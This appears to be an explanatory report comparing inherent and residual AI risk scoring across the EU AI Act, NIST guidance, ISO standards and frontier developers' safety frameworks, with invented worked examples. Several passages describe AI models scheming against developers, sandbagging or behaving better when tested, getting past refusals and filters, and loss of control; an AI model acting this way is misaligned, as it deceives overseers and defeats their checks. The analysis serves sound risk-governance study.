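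An inherent risk score that assumes no controls would be of limited use under the Act. The Act requires human oversight and several other safeguards for high-risk systems, so the score would apply to a system that providers may not legally sell in the EU.

The high-risk classification is closer to inherent risk, because the legislators judged the danger of a use before counting the provider's controls. The European Commission explains in the draft guidelines that classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, and that a provider cannot avoid it simply by requiring human involvement.

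The comparison is limited because the legislators judged whole categories of use and did not rate the likelihood or impact of harm from a particular system. A provider can also claim an exemption if its system does not profile people and performs only, for example, a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. Human involvement can help to show that the task is narrow or preparatory, so it has some bearing on the classification.

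Classification also serves the Treasury's second purpose for inherent risk, avoiding unnecessary controls. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, the Act imposes no compulsory measures on minimal-risk systems because it treats their risks as already acceptable. But the high-risk label does not show how much a provider's system depends on its safeguards, so an organisation that wants to know this has to work it out separately.

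### A recruitment system with two hazards

Suppose a provider sells a system that ranks job applicants and rejects those with low scores. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice.

The provider finds two hazards. The system marks people down for career breaks and misreads some foreign qualifications. Following the order in paragraph 5, the provider first retrains the model to give less weight to career breaks and improves how it reads certificates. It then has the system send uncertain cases to a recruiter, and finally trains employers to recognise both problems.

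Some wrongful rejections remain. The provider has decided to accept them if they affect no more than 5% of the qualified applicants in any group. It tests the system on 1,000 qualified applicants, 100 of whom both trained abroad and took a career break. In these invented results, no applicant is rejected because of more than one hazard.

| Qualified applicants | Rejected over career breaks | Rejected over misread qualifications | Total |
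|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who trained abroad and took a break | 4 | 4 | 8 (8%) |
| 900 others | 6 | 6 | 12 (1.3%) |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 (2%) |

Each hazard alone affects 4% of the smaller group, which is within the limit. Together they affect 8%, which is over it. The average for all applicants is 2%, so a provider that looked only at the average would miss the problem.

The total depends on how much the two hazards overlap. If both had affected the same four people in the smaller group, that group's total would be 4% and the system would pass. Overlap increased the loss with the forged invoices, but here it reduces the harm because the system can reject a person only once.

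The real figure could also be worse than 8%. If the provider tested each hazard separately, recruiters had only one kind of uncertain case to check in each test. In normal use they will have both kinds, and may check each case less carefully.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for providers of such systems. For this part of Article 9, providers define acceptable residual risk, then state the residual risk for each hazard and for the whole system and explain why each is acceptable. In the example, the provider would have to defend the 5% limit as well as the test results. Some rejected applicants might reasonably object to any limit above zero, particularly if the rejections amount to unlawful discrimination. The provider also has to choose the limit before it sees the 8%, because paragraph 8 requires testing against thresholds defined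 in advance.

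## Before-and-after scoring in AI risk frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Under Article 9, providers must judge residual risk but need not score inherent risk. The main American guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), takes a similar approach. It is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, for organisations that develop or use AI. It uses ISO's definition of residual risk, the risk remaining after treatment.

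NIST asks organisations to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, set their own limit on the risk they will tolerate, and show that a system's residual risk is within that limit before deploying it. None of NIST's steps for mapping, measuring or managing risk requires them to score a risk as it would be without controls.

One step, Manage 1.4, is for organisations to document the residual risks to a system's buyers and end users. NIST expects this to make providers consider the risks of releasing the system and to warn users about possible harm. However, Manage 1.4 defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which could be narrower than ISO's definition. Suppose a company cuts its chatbot's leaks of personal data from 100 a year to 10 and does nothing about wrong medical advice. Under ISO's definition, the residual risk includes the ten remaining leaks. Read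 literally, Manage 1.4 covers only the medical advice, because the company has mitigated the leaks. Users need to know about both, so ISO's definition is better to follow.

Two international standards from 2023 also cover AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management. A NIST comparison table lists clauses from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. None of the clause titles mentions inherent risk, but the clauses themselves could still require a score before controls. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk management standards require organisations to consider how well their controls work and whether they could fail. An organisation can do that without scoring inherent risk.

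### OpenAI's two scores

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have come closer to scoring risks before and after controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a scorecard with "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" levels for four types of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. "Mitigation" is OpenAI's word for a control. Each level was low, medium, high or critical.

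OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model with and without mitigations, and to use the two scores for different decisions. For the first score, testers would look for the worst case they could find without mitigations, including in copies of the model trained further for the misuse in question. For the second, they would look for the worst case with mitigations in place.

| Score | Level | Consequence |
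|---|---|---|
| Pre-mitigation | High or critical | OpenAI must strengthen security against theft of the model |
| Post-mitigation | Medium or below | OpenAI may deploy the model |
| Post-mitigation | High or below | OpenAI may develop the model further |

OpenAI based its security requirements on the pre-mitigation score because someone who steals a model can run it without OpenAI's filters and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. This rule put into practice HM Treasury's first reason for recording inherent risk, which was to know the exposure if control failed. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, a model scores high for persuasion before mitigation and medium after it. OpenAI could release that model, but would have to secure it as a high-risk one.

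Running the same tests twice can miss controls outside the model. OpenAI counted releasing a model only to trusted users as a possible mitigation. But a test of whether the model can help with a cyberattack gives the same result whoever the users are.

OpenAI specified who could accept the residual risk, as a good risk register does. A Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

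### From scores to capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the scorecard with two reports. The Capabilities Report covers whether a model has reached a High or Critical threshold of dangerous ability. To find out, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. If the model reaches a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the controls against each, the evidence that they work, and an assessment of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the controls "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision.

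OpenAI explained that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. The Safeguards Report can count a control that leaves the model's abilities unchanged, which solves the problem with trusted users. But the framework no longer includes an after-controls score, and OpenAI does not state how low the residual risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, similarly finds the new structure more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little.

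In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices meet Californian and EU rules, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate controls. The announcement concerned what the model could do before controls, not how much risk would remain with them.

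Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two other leading developers, also begin with capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined both companies' frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Version 2.2 required stricter controls for more dangerous capabilities. At the level called ASL-3, the controls had to make it highly unlikely that attackers with realistic resources could consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. This describes acceptable residual risk, though "highly unlikely" is not quantified. Anthropic had not written an equivalent for the next level, ASL-4.

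Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels and matches them with levels of security against theft. It links these capabilities to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but does not define that phrase. For misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, the company sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk because it considers its thresholds exploratory.

It is often unclear who accepts the remaining risk. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks do not specify who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer.

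### Testing a model without its controls

Staff scoring inherent risk in a register have to imagine their organisation without controls, but an AI developer can switch some controls off and see what the model does. In an invented example, a developer tests a model that has been trained to refuse harmful requests and has a separate filter to block dangerous answers. The developer sends the model 1,000 harmful requests in each of four conditions.

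| Controls in use | Requests that receive useful help |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Refusals only | 60 |
| Filter only | 90 |
| Both | 30 |

The first row gives the before-controls level and the last row gives the after-controls level. The middle rows give the level when one control fails. If someone finds a way around the refusals, the number rises from 30 to 90.

The table also shows that the two controls tend to fail on the same requests. Refusals let through 10% of the requests that would otherwise succeed, and the filter lets through 15%. If these failures were independent, only 9 requests would get past both controls, but 30 do, perhaps because the same unusual wording works against both. Testing each control separately would miss this overlap.

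However, a developer can observe only part of the "before" state. It can turn off a filter, but if it removed dangerous material from the training data, it would have to train another model to see the effect. It also cannot remove outside controls, such as policing or the checks that laboratory suppliers make on their customers. As with inherent scores, two developers can compare their results only if they removed the same controls.

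Developers publish before-and-after results for particular controls. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The two organisations reported that a training method called deliberative alignment reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept what remains as residual risk. But the developer also needs a reason to think that the rate in ordinary use is close to the rate in tests.

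### Why a test result is not a risk score

A capability test measures what a model can do, but the likelihood of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what else they need, and how often they try. In the invented example, 3% of harmful requests succeed with both controls working. If each request has an independent 3% chance of succeeding, someone who tries 20 times has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. A successful request may still not lead to harm, because the person may lack the skill or materials to use the answer.

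Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with older industries, where regulators set limits on the likelihood of harm itself. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. They can use it to decide when to add controls, but it makes it harder to justify how strong those controls need to be.

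In risk modelling, researchers divide an attack into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, and then estimate how much an AI model would help the attacker. The steps in a ransomware attack might include collecting email addresses, writing malware and sending convincing messages. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have applied one such method to nine cybersecurity risks. They warn that such estimates are hard to make for rare, severe events with little historical data.

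Tests can also understate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound. An underestimate matters more in OpenAI's framework than in a risk register, where an inherent score that is too low need not affect the residual score. In the framework, a capability result that is too low can leave the model rated below the threshold at which the company has to assess the controls.

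A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and make the risk before controls look lower than it is. It could also behave better than usual when testers check its controls, which would make the risk after controls look too low. Comparing the two levels would not reveal the problem, because both would be too low. OpenAI lists two possible responses to sandbagging: finding a test method that overcomes it, or making a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability.

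Evidence about controls is also thin. Many are new, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that some have no sustained record in real use. Unlearning, for example, aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. It works in most situations, but attackers can often bring the knowledge back with clever prompts or a little further training. A developer that assumed the knowledge was gone would underestimate the residual risk.

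### How much remaining risk is acceptable

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. One researcher did the initial governance scoring for every framework, and another did the initial scoring for the other three areas. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two more researchers reviewed all the scores.

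Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with existing practices.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none expressed it as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a firm numerical target for its controls against misuse, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to bypass them below 1%. Without such limits, nobody outside a company can check whether its residual risk is within tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had shown that its controls would keep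 residual risk below its stated tolerance.

Within risk treatment, companies scored lowest on measures against loss of control, in which developers can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Most companies described research they hoped to do. Without evidence that such measures work, a cautious developer would give this risk the same score before and after controls, as the Treasury's register does for severe weather.

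These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with good practices and vague documents would score badly, and one with good documents and poor practices could score well. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without publishing a report on its test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share them. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and reasonable assessors could disagree about some scores. But the absence of any stated probability is a fact that depends little on how strict the assessors were.

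The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is stricter about risk acceptance. Developers of the most powerful models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers who sign must set criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that miss some of its abilities, and controls that people circumvent or turn off. A developer that would accept a 1% chance of some harm, but thinks its estimate could be four times too low, might require an estimate of 0.25% or less. HM Treasury's 2004 definition of residual risk made no allowance for controls that fail.

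Because the safety margin covers failures of controls, this test applies to residual risk. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate", a combination of likelihood and impact, or a probability with a range of damage in euros. The Code also requires developers to give their reasons for deployment. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often lack the safety margin.

Many developers instead consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline may be the world without the model, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. This differs from the baseline for inherent risk, which removes the controls rather than the model. Marginal risk can be useful because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if the baseline moves with each new model, small increases can add up unnoticed. For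 example, if each model adds 5% to the risk left by the last, the risk is 63% higher after ten models.

OpenAI allowed for weaker controls if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent ones, as did version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Under OpenAI's conditions, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its controls more protective than the competitor's. These conditions limit a race to lower standards, but the acceptable level of residual risk would still depend partly on what the least careful developer does.

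### Safety cases and the person who accepts the risk

Some developers now use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Two common types correspond to the scores before and after controls in a risk register. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, so the risk is low even without controls. In a control argument, the developer claims that the controls would prevent harm even if the model could do it. As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on control arguments, which require evidence that the controls work.

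Feakins and colleagues argue that existing work on safety cases for frontier AI focuses too much on the decision to deploy. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not simply because they did not crash in tests. They want developers to record how they tried to remove or reduce each hazard from the start of development, and what risk remains. A named risk owner would then accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

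One example is the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model learns dangerous information from its training data, which is too large for the developer to filter completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, then adds deliberative alignment because the first method is imperfect. The risk owner may then accept that training on human feedback has made the model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

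The example is useful because it includes sycophancy, a new risk created by a control, which a register might easily omit. But the owner also has to accept the CBRN risk from harmful requests that still get through. That risk is far more serious and needs its own estimate and decision.

Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP, the "grossly disproportionate" test that Teichmann reads into Article 9, for deciding when a developer has done enough. They suggest that it helps with risks such as human extinction, where the harm seems infinite and even a tiny probability of it would outweigh everything else. But if the harm counted as infinite, no cost of reducing the risk could be grossly disproportionate, and the developer could never stop. The test works only once someone has put a finite value on the harm, and the people who would suffer it have a strong claim to take part in setting that value.
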